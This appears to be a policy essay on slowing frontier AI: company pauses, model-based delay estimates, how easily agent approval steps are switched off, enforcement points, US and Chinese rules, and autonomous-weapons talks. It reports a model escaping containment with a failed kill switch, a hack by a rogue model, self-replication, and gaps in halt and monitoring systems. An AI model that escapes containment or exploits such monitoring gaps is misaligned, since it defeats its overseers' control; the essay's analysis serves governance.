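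Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2025, openly aims to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces for training and testing agents. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), its founders argue that full automation is unavoidable. They point out that inventors working separately often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that societies isolated from each other developed similar technologies. They also expect firms whose AI only assists workers to lose to firms whose AI replaces them. They conclude that people can choose only whether to hasten the change or wait for others to bring it about.

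The history is good evidence that somebody will eventually build a very useful technology if it is possible. It is much weaker evidence about when that will happen or with what safeguards. A delay of a few years could matter a great deal if people used the time to develop better controls. Mechanize also has a financial interest in the outcome its founders consider unavoidable.

### What they have held back

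After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives a second reason: preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. SmarterX reports that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning stayed on hold after the two weeks.

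OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* indicates that the existing way of stopping the model was also unreliable.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central halt system called Control Room. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build an off-switch into each job. If Control Room fails, frontier research jobs stop producing output. OpenAI concedes that a more capable model might still get past its barriers, and has its strongest models keep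 looking for weaknesses.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring program gives the order. In August OpenAI set a goal of raising an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, about 50 times as long. Control Room would therefore help most if monitoring also became faster. The monitoring system can now pause a run automatically when it detects a breach, so it doesn't have to wait for staff to act on an alarm. In June, staff saw an alarm and let the test continue.

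Anthropic's main restraint is a delay in pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects. The delay does not affect models already on sale.

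Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has estimated the effect of these measures with a model of how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland (2026) reports the median results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

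| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for new models | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait for new models | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

The six-week delay has little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the delayed run can use better ones. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because the estimate assumes it applies repeatedly as AI takes over the research.

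Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back. Even the 126-day delay they estimate for a 60-day wait is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

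These estimates all depend on one uncertain model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. The figure also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, and a company can be better prepared for them without postponing them. If 100 people spend six weeks on safety instead of capabilities, they do about 3,000 working days of safety work, whether or not the arrival date changes.

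### The request to the Security Council

In July, before the pauses, 1,386 staff at the frontier companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

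On 23 September, Amodei and Sam Altman took the request to the United Nations Security Council. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, quote Altman's warning that "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

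Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the council that the companies were admitting that governments could not rely on them to prevent disaster. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forcing countries to take sides and called for open-source models, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Open models would make a shared pause harder, because developers cannot recall a model that others have downloaded.

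American opposition matters especially because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. It also makes their request hard to interpret, because a company risks little by asking for rules that its own government is likely to refuse. Its position on national legislation is better evidence of what it would accept. Amodei has proposed letting the US government block both the release and the internal training of dangerous models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes him opposing any federal law that would stop states from going further or weaken companies' liability for harm.

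### When competition is a good reason to continue

Amodei still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

A comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argues that a careful company should stay in the race to build the most powerful AI. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent if the careful company builds it first and 60 per cent if a less careful rival does. If the careful company has an even chance of being first, staying in the race gives a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome, compared with 60 per cent if it drops out.

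That result assumes that the company's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If competition makes both companies hurry, and hurrying lowers each one's chances by 15 percentage points, staying gives only a 55 per cent chance of a good outcome. Dropping out is then better, provided the rival slows down once it has nobody to beat. Mowshowitz similarly objects that Anthropic's racing leads others to race. Anthropic replies that it also leads them to copy its safety practices. An outsider would need to know which effect is larger, and each company has an interest in overestimating the good it does by taking part.

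Companies face a coordination problem when each would accept a common limit, but slowing down alone would mostly give the lead to a less careful competitor. Amodei notes that some agreements between companies to limit the pace would be legally difficult without government support. How long a company can pause alone without falling behind depends on its lead. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead could therefore stop for six weeks and stay ahead, but not for two years.

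Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, and that no American company, or even the whole country, could slow down that much alone without falling behind. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei seems to think much less time would be enough. They disagree about competition in large part because they disagree about how hard the safety problem is.

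Competition is an excuse for skipping a precaution that would barely reduce a company's lead, if at all. Letting in outside evaluators or testing an off-switch hardly slows research. Better security for a model's weights can even protect a lead, because a rival that steals them doesn't have to train its own model. Competition is also an excuse when a company cites it in public while lobbying against a rule that would bind its competitors too. A company that has already paused alone, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have, can't plausibly claim that every unilateral pause is impossible.

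### Whether safety research and large benefits justify the next model

Developers also argue that they need strong models to learn how to make such models safe. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how alignment succeeds and fails.

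This is a good reason to keep studying current models, but a weaker reason to train the next ones. If current models already show the problems, researchers can work on them while developers delay training stronger models. A developer that wants to go ahead for this reason should name a safety question it cannot answer with the models it has. OpenAI hopes an automated researcher could also do alignment research, but it accepts that safety may not keep pace with capability and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

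The argument from benefits deserves more weight than critics sometimes give it, because people can die as a result of delay. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, so that a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths. That is under 0.4 per cent of the people now alive, so the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the risk of human extinction by half a percentage point.

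Someone who expects a delay to reduce the risk by less than that has a reasonable case for going ahead. But the benefits of medical AI do not automatically justify automating AI research. OpenAI itself writes that the advantages of automated research don't mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement.

### Judging a voluntary limit from outside

A limit is more credible if the company announced beforehand what would start and end it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, so the August pause followed partly from an earlier promise. However, the company's leaders can reject its safety group's advice. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which builds the argument from competition into the policy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks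 first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August.

A pause also needs a condition for ending it. When Amodei announced the delay to pretraining, he gave a starting month and the aim of improving security and alignment, but outsiders can't tell from these whether the model will be ready in January. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would give outsiders something to examine, though OpenAI describes full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation, as an aspiration.

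A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out from the announcement alone. Amodei has promised evaluators from groups such as METR access similar to an employee's. 机器之心's *AI真的跑太快？* (2026) describes this as including desks, entry passes, company computers and the right to publish important findings about risk without edits by Anthropic. With access to plans and computing records from before the announcement, the evaluators could find out whether the company had changed its schedule.

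OpenAI's figures show that a restriction can burden a company less than it first appears to. In the week after OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra on 7 August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent. Staff moved other work onto the free machines, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. The restriction may still have made Astra safer, but it did little to reduce the company's research as a whole. OpenAI's expanded monitoring is a clearer burden, since SmarterX estimates that it uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models.

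*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of its announcement. Investors may have valued the caution or considered the delay too small to matter.

| Limit | What started it | What outsiders can check | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | An attack, and a threshold set in advance | Computing figures that OpenAI chose to publish | Two weeks of some training, and longer for the largest run |
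| OpenAI's September pause | A model reaching the internet | OpenAI's own account | 11 days of work on its most capable models |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The company's decision to raise its standard | Planned evaluators, if they can see training schedules | At least six weeks, and over 100 staff moved |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Completion of a model that advances the frontier | Planned evaluators, if they can see how staff use new models | Two weeks' use of each such model in capabilities research |

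A legislator should give little weight to a limit that the company can redefine, that nobody else can check and that requires the company to give up almost nothing. The 14-day wait would be the easiest of these four to turn into law, because it has a clear start and a fixed length. A regulator would still have to decide which models advance the frontier, since a company could otherwise avoid the wait by calling each new model a minor update.

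## Enforcing a limit on agents that anyone can assemble

A ban on fully autonomous agents would have to reach everyone who writes or installs a scaffold, whereas a waiting period for new frontier models would bind only a few companies that regulators already know. Once a capable model exists, making it fully autonomous takes almost no extra effort, and a user can switch the same program from supervised to unsupervised within hours.

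### How little it takes to remove the approval step

The simplest approval step is a condition such as `if user_approves(action): run(action)`. If a programmer deletes the condition, the agent acts without waiting for approval. The model needs no new training, because it only produces requests. Training a model to ask before it acts doesn't prevent this, since the code running the agent can answer "yes" automatically. Many products include a setting that turns approval off.

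AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released at the end of March 2023, made the idea popular. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop with tools for searching the web and handling files. By default it asked the user to authorise each command, but the `--continuous` option turned this off. Within about a month, more than 100,000 people had starred (roughly, bookmarked) the project on GitHub. The agent often got stuck repeating itself on longer jobs, so its autonomy posed little danger.

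OpenClaw, which the programmer Peter Steinberger first released under another name in late 2025, could draw on much better models. When Steinberger announced its present name in January 2026, it had over 100,000 stars and had drawn two million visitors in a week. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through ordinary chat apps, and can start itself at intervals to check for tasks. It can also control a browser in which the user is already logged in, as Pattison and colleagues describe, so a website may detect only the user's normal account.

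Stars don't measure how many people run a program, or how many of them switch off its approvals. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, cite a broader estimate that the adoption of coding agents in early 2026 was close to 30 per cent on GitHub overall and 76 per cent in new projects. These figures include agents whose users check every line.

A ban on full autonomy would prohibit combining parts that are each lawful. The evidence of a breach might be one line in a settings file on a private computer, which the owner could change back before an inspector arrived. If the agent uses a downloaded model, no company receives its requests, so no company can notice that nobody is approving them. Peter Cihon addressed the enforcement of human oversight in *Chilling Autonomy* (2024), and he and colleagues later proposed judging autonomy by inspecting code. Inspection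 can reveal a missing approval step in a product on sale, but only if the inspector has the code and the customer hasn't altered it.

### Where a rule could take effect

| Who could enforce it | What they can see | What they can stop | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests to its own models, and their timing | Accounts that break its terms | Agents on downloaded models |
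| Host of models or code | Uploads and downloads | New downloads | Copies that people already have |
| Cloud or chip supplier | The customer and the amount of computing | Large training runs, unidentified customers | Agents on one rented chip or a home computer |
| Bank or identity service | The account's owner and each payment | Payments above a cap, anonymous accounts | Harm that involves no payment, some cryptocurrency |
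| Website or project that receives the agent's work | What arrives | Logins, purchases, contributions | Agents that pass for people |
| Deploying firm | Its settings and logs | Any agent it knows about | Agents that staff install without telling anyone |
| Insurer or court | Records, after a claim | Insurance cover, repeated misconduct | Owners whom nobody can find |

A model developer has the closest view, but it cannot see whether a person approved an action before the scaffold carried it out. It can only infer this from timing. If an agent sends 300 tool requests in ten minutes, a person would have only two seconds for each, too little time to read them. But an agent would produce the same pattern if a programmer had sensibly allowed it to run harmless tests without asking. The developer could use timing to select accounts for a closer look, but hardly to prove a breach.

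Cloud companies can readily notice a training run that fills a data centre, but they would struggle to notice an agent running on a single chip that rents for a dollar or two an hour. They also do not normally know what a customer's program is doing, and making them find out would expose the work of every other customer.

The deploying firm knows most about its own agents, but it may have a reason to break the rule. Suppose the firm with the payments agent saves 400 euros a day by not employing a clerk, or 100,000 euros over 250 working days. If the law requires the clerk and inspectors catch one offender in 100 each year, the fine must exceed ten million euros to make breaking the law unprofitable on average. If inspectors catch nine in ten, a fine of about 111,000 euros is enough.

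Moving the rule to banks makes violations much easier to detect. A law could require banks to get confirmation from a second person for any payment above 10,000 euros, whoever or whatever prepared it. Inspectors would then visit a few banks instead of every firm that might own an agent. A firm could still evade the rule by giving its agent the second person's login, but that would take deliberate deception, which is easier to punish than leaving a box unticked.

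### Recognising an agent from outside

Websites used to recognise automated visitors by their inhuman speed, their network addresses and the technical traces of their browsers. Many programs also obeyed a file called robots.txt that states what automated visitors may read on a site. According to Pattison and colleagues, agents that operate an ordinary browser have undermined these methods, and can avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that exposed earlier programs. When websites add new barriers, people soon find ways around them.

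Website owners can also turn to the law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may apply when somebody gets around a site's technical controls, and the site's terms of service may contractually forbid automated access. Nikita Bier, head of product at the social network X, threatened to ban users who experimented with access of the kind OpenClaw provides. These measures punish the account holder, so the site doesn't have to find out who wrote the agent.

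Pattison and colleagues think that sites already block too much. They say that someone entitled to use a service should usually be able to send an agent instead, and that a site should restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and by the least restrictive means. This is a fair objection to a shop that blocks agents because they compare prices, but a weaker one when an unsupervised agent creates work for volunteers.

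If sites could check visitors' credentials, they could refuse important actions from anyone without them. Agents would then have a reason to identify themselves, and sites would have less need to search for hidden ones. But human visitors might also have to prove who they are, and some have good reasons to stay anonymous. A credential also shows who is responsible for an agent, but not whether that person is watching it.

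### Open-source projects that turn autonomous agents away

Some receivers already enforce a ban. Open-source software projects let strangers propose changes, which volunteers have to read. In September 2026 Hora and colleagues published a study of 281 policies on AI use, drawn mostly from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub.

Of the 281 policies, 83.3 per cent permit or encourage AI in code, and 14.9 per cent forbid it. But 67.3 per cent require a high level of human involvement, for example that contributors understand and test what they submit. The policies also include 188 measures against low-quality AI work, of which 26 are bans on autonomous agents, so at most about one policy in 11 contains such a ban.

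The code editor Zed refuses contributions from autonomous agents, and Bitcoin's developers say such agents should not open or drive proposals. Starship, a tool for programmers' command lines, prohibits contributions through OpenClaw or any other unsupervised agent running in a loop. The llama.cpp project, whose software many people use to run downloaded models on their own computers, addresses agents directly in its policy, telling any agent without human oversight to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets.

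An instruction like that works only on an agent that reads and obeys it. The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, have a stronger method. They label a proposal "maybe automated" if it seems to have had no human involvement, and close it after three days unless a real person responds. An agent could write the response, but the maintainers can decline the work without proving anything or finding the agent's owner. Other projects ban repeat offenders, and the maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, publish a list of people who submitted bad AI work, and other projects can use it.

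These rules are also easy to introduce. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted solely to AI policy and found that 84 were created in 2026. The study describes what the policies require but does not measure how often agents get past them. A project that wrongly rejects a careful newcomer loses a contributor, and PocketBase even temporarily stopped accepting proposals from outsiders. Each ban protects only the project that adopts it, and the agent can still go elsewhere. That is enough for a volunteer with too much to read, but not for a government worried about loss of control.

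### Three American bills

In September 2026 members of the US Congress put forward three quite different proposals.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would enforce it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Models that improve themselves recursively, or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until safeguards exist and an agency approves | A new federal agency, with independent auditors inside frontier companies | Criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system |
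| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligent AI permanently, and advanced AI development until rules exist | A new cabinet-level agency | Up to 20 years in prison, and the "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | No kind of agent | Federal agencies, through their own security and purchasing | None announced |

Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, would regulate the laboratories that develop models. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new agency would license both the training and the deployment of models, and set standards for test environments and off-switches. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. The planned ban on self-modification would cover retraining and changes to shutdown controls, two of the three kinds that need separate limits. It would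 not apply to an ordinary agent whose owner has switched off approvals, because a person made that change.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, depends on its definition of superintelligence. According to the sponsors' summary, a system is superintelligent if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. A second test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some present models might meet the first test, depending on how many tasks count as a broad range. The wording about easy modification is useful because it would stop a developer from escaping the ban by leaving out a scaffold that any customer could add. It also makes it harder for a developer to know in advance whether its model is legal, which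 matters when the penalty is 20 years in prison.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, is the only one of the three mainly about agents in use. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it, and revoking its access (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). NIST would have a year to do this, and the standards would be voluntary for most organisations (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). Federal contractors would have to meet them, so the practical penalty is losing government business.

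Gottheimer compares registering agents to licence plates, in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). The comparison makes the bill sound stricter than it is, because driving without a plate is illegal, while most firms could legally run an unregistered agent. Lawler argues that "A pause is not a safeguard", since it would not list the agents already on a hospital's network. That is right about agents in use, but a list of a hospital's agents would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face. Some of the bill's supporters, such as the network security company Palo Alto Networks, stand to sell products that help firms comply.

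None of the three proposals had become law by early December. At the end of September, Khanna had shared a summary of his but was still planning to introduce it. The Sanders-Casar bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). In mid-September, the Senate had no timetable for a vote on Sanders's proposal or on two others about AI safety, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any unfinished bill.

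Attention has since moved to proposals closer to Khanna's. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before release, which the journalists consider a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A separate bill, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would let federal evaluators request developers' figures on AI-driven research, including estimates of how much work is completed without human review. These figures would help outsiders judge whether people still direct the research.

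### China's rules on services and workplaces

China's general measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so they are easier to apply to a company selling an agent than to a laboratory testing one or a programmer running one at home.

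The authorities have also used their power as an employer. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg, they moved to stop state agencies and state-owned companies, including banks, from running OpenClaw on office computers. An employer can enforce such a rule by controlling what staff install, without deciding whether a particular copy of OpenClaw is fully autonomous. This measure would be weaker where the state owns fewer large firms.

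### Whether imperfect enforcement is good enough

Supporters of a limit can reply that no law stops everyone, and that governments need to control only the dangerous cases. A poorly supervised agent that sorts photographs doesn't matter much. If the agents that could cause a catastrophe need rare models, a lot of money or a data centre full of chips, a government can watch the few organisations that have these resources.

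Whether a limit on agents works depends on how many people could build a dangerous one. If each builder has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year with *n* builders is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The last column assumes a rule that stops nine builders in ten.

| Builders without a rule | Chance of a catastrophe, no rule | Chance with the rule |
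|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The same rule goes from excellent in the first row to useless in the last. The number of builders matters less for smaller harms, such as fraud or spam. If each agent does about the same damage, stopping nine in ten prevents about nine-tenths of the damage, however many agents there are. Incomplete enforcement is therefore a weak objection to rules against everyday harm or rules for frontier developers, but a strong objection to relying on a ban once a catastrophic ability has become cheap.

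Some legislators have aimed their bills at the few developers with large resources. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in July in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. According to the announcement, the bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI.

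Those thresholds exempt small firms and leave inspectors few companies to check. But if a company must meet both to be covered, one that spends $100 million on a model and then gives it away may earn too little to qualify, although its model would be the hardest to shut down. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* puts the penalty at up to $20 million per violation, which is 4 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million but only 0.1 per cent for one earning $20 billion. An order to shut a model down would probably worry the larger company more than the fine.

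Scarcity also doesn't last. The replication experiment by Air and colleagues showed that a downloadable model small enough to fit on one chip can already copy itself in an easy setting. A rule for frontier developers can delay when a dangerous ability becomes easy to obtain, and keep those developers from releasing the weights in the meantime. The delay is valuable if people use it to repair weak software and build checks into banks, websites and cloud services.

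Money remains a constraint for longer, because running many agents costs far more than running one. At $1.50 an hour each, 10,000 chips cost $360,000 a day, and a cloud company would want to know who was paying. An agent that breaks into other people's machines avoids the bill, so this constraint depends on how well those machines are defended.

Legislators therefore have good reason to license the training and release of the most capable models, which few developers build, and to give regulators access to those developers' internal tests. For cheap agents, a general ban on switching off human approval of an agent's actions would mostly catch people who keep honest records. Rules on what banks, employers and websites may accept from any agent would reach more careless people and some malicious ones, and would work even when nobody knows who assembled the agent.

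## Learning from the campaign to ban autonomous weapons

Since 2013, campaigners have been trying to get governments to outlaw autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has switched them on. It is the longest-running attempt to ban a kind of machine autonomy. National laws cannot bind foreign armies, so a ban across countries needs a treaty. Governments still don't have one, though in some ways this should have been an easy case. The harm is death, most governments say they want rules, and they have a place to negotiate them.

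### From a campaign to a draft text

A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Later that year, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes three years of informal meetings from 2014, after which governments set up a formal group of experts. In 2021 the group could not agree on its report to that year's review conference, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*.

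The campaign's main demand is for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants a treaty to prohibit weapons that inherently lack such control, prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and require meaningful human control over all other weapons with some autonomy. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude nominal oversight, such as an operator spending a few seconds approving each target on a list. Supporters' reasons for the demand include the dignity of the people targeted and Sparrow's argument that somebody must answer for each death.

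Governments have never agreed on what makes control meaningful. US military policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. By September 2025, the experts were debating the meaning of a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control" (Reaching Critical Will, 2025).

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed forbidding some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, an approach that depends less on defining control. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes the two types the ICRC would forbid: weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, and weapons that target people. For the rest, the ICRC has proposed limits on the kinds of target, on how long, how widely and how often a weapon may attack, and on its use near civilians, and a person would have to be able to intervene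 in time. These rules would still allow a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than any sailor could react, but would forbid a drone that hunts soldiers.

Votes in the UN General Assembly made support for new rules look stronger than it was. In late 2023, 164 states backed a resolution from Austria and 43 co-sponsors that stressed the urgent need to act, according to the ICRC. The resolution was not binding, and a government could vote for it without wanting a treaty. Far fewer states were ready to negotiate one. Reaching Critical Will reports that 42 declared themselves ready in September 2025, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 by August 2026.

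### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so. Halfway through the week, the campaign announced that *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

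Russia began by contesting the procedure. Løvold (2026) had reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to oppose letting observers such as the European Union speak. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its objections led the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but news agencies reported the same main events. He describes how the text changed as supporters of a treaty made one concession after another.

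| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument "containing binding and non-binding elements" |
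| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The 2:00 version no longer contained a promise of a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference ended after four in the morning with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. It is still undecided whether that instrument will be binding.

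The United States and Israel also oppose binding rules. Løvold blames both the Americans and the Russians for weakening the text. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the weaker outcome to Russia's opposition in particular. Russia made the last recorded objections, so nobody outside the negotiations can know whether the United States would have blocked the stronger text on its own.

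Julien Thoeni, the conference's Swiss president, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament, though Nakamitsu conceded that the glass could look half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, called the result "an empty agreement" and urged frustrated governments to take the issue elsewhere. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

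Earlier mandates help in judging between these views. In 2021 governments told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to a United Nations (2022) document. In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). The task is now to produce the instrument itself. The product has become more definite in five years, but its legal force is as unsettled as it was in 2021. Thoeni told the news agency AFP that the coming talks should work out which weapons to forbid and which to regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). This split between prohibition and regulation follows the ICRC's structure, but any one government can still block it.

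### Why the talks stalled

The CCW has 128 members and decides by consensus, so each has a veto in practice. If every member independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, all 128 would accept it only 28 per cent of the time (0.99¹²⁸). Governments don't decide independently, but the calculation shows how little opposition is needed to block a text. A two-thirds vote would need 86 members. The 98 states in favour of a binding instrument include a few outside the CCW, but it could probably have passed such a vote. In *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*, Varella (2024) had already reported in a headline that the minority had won again at an earlier round of talks.

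Consensus also rewards delay, because a government that prefers the status quo gets what it wants whenever the talks fail. There has been plenty to dispute in the definitions, so such a government can stall without arguing that autonomous weapons are good. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Stop Killer Robots objects to the word "lethal" in the official name because it sees lethality as an effect of a weapon rather than a feature. A loose definition would cover missile defences that navies have used for decades, while a strict one would let an army avoid the rules by adding a person who approves everything.

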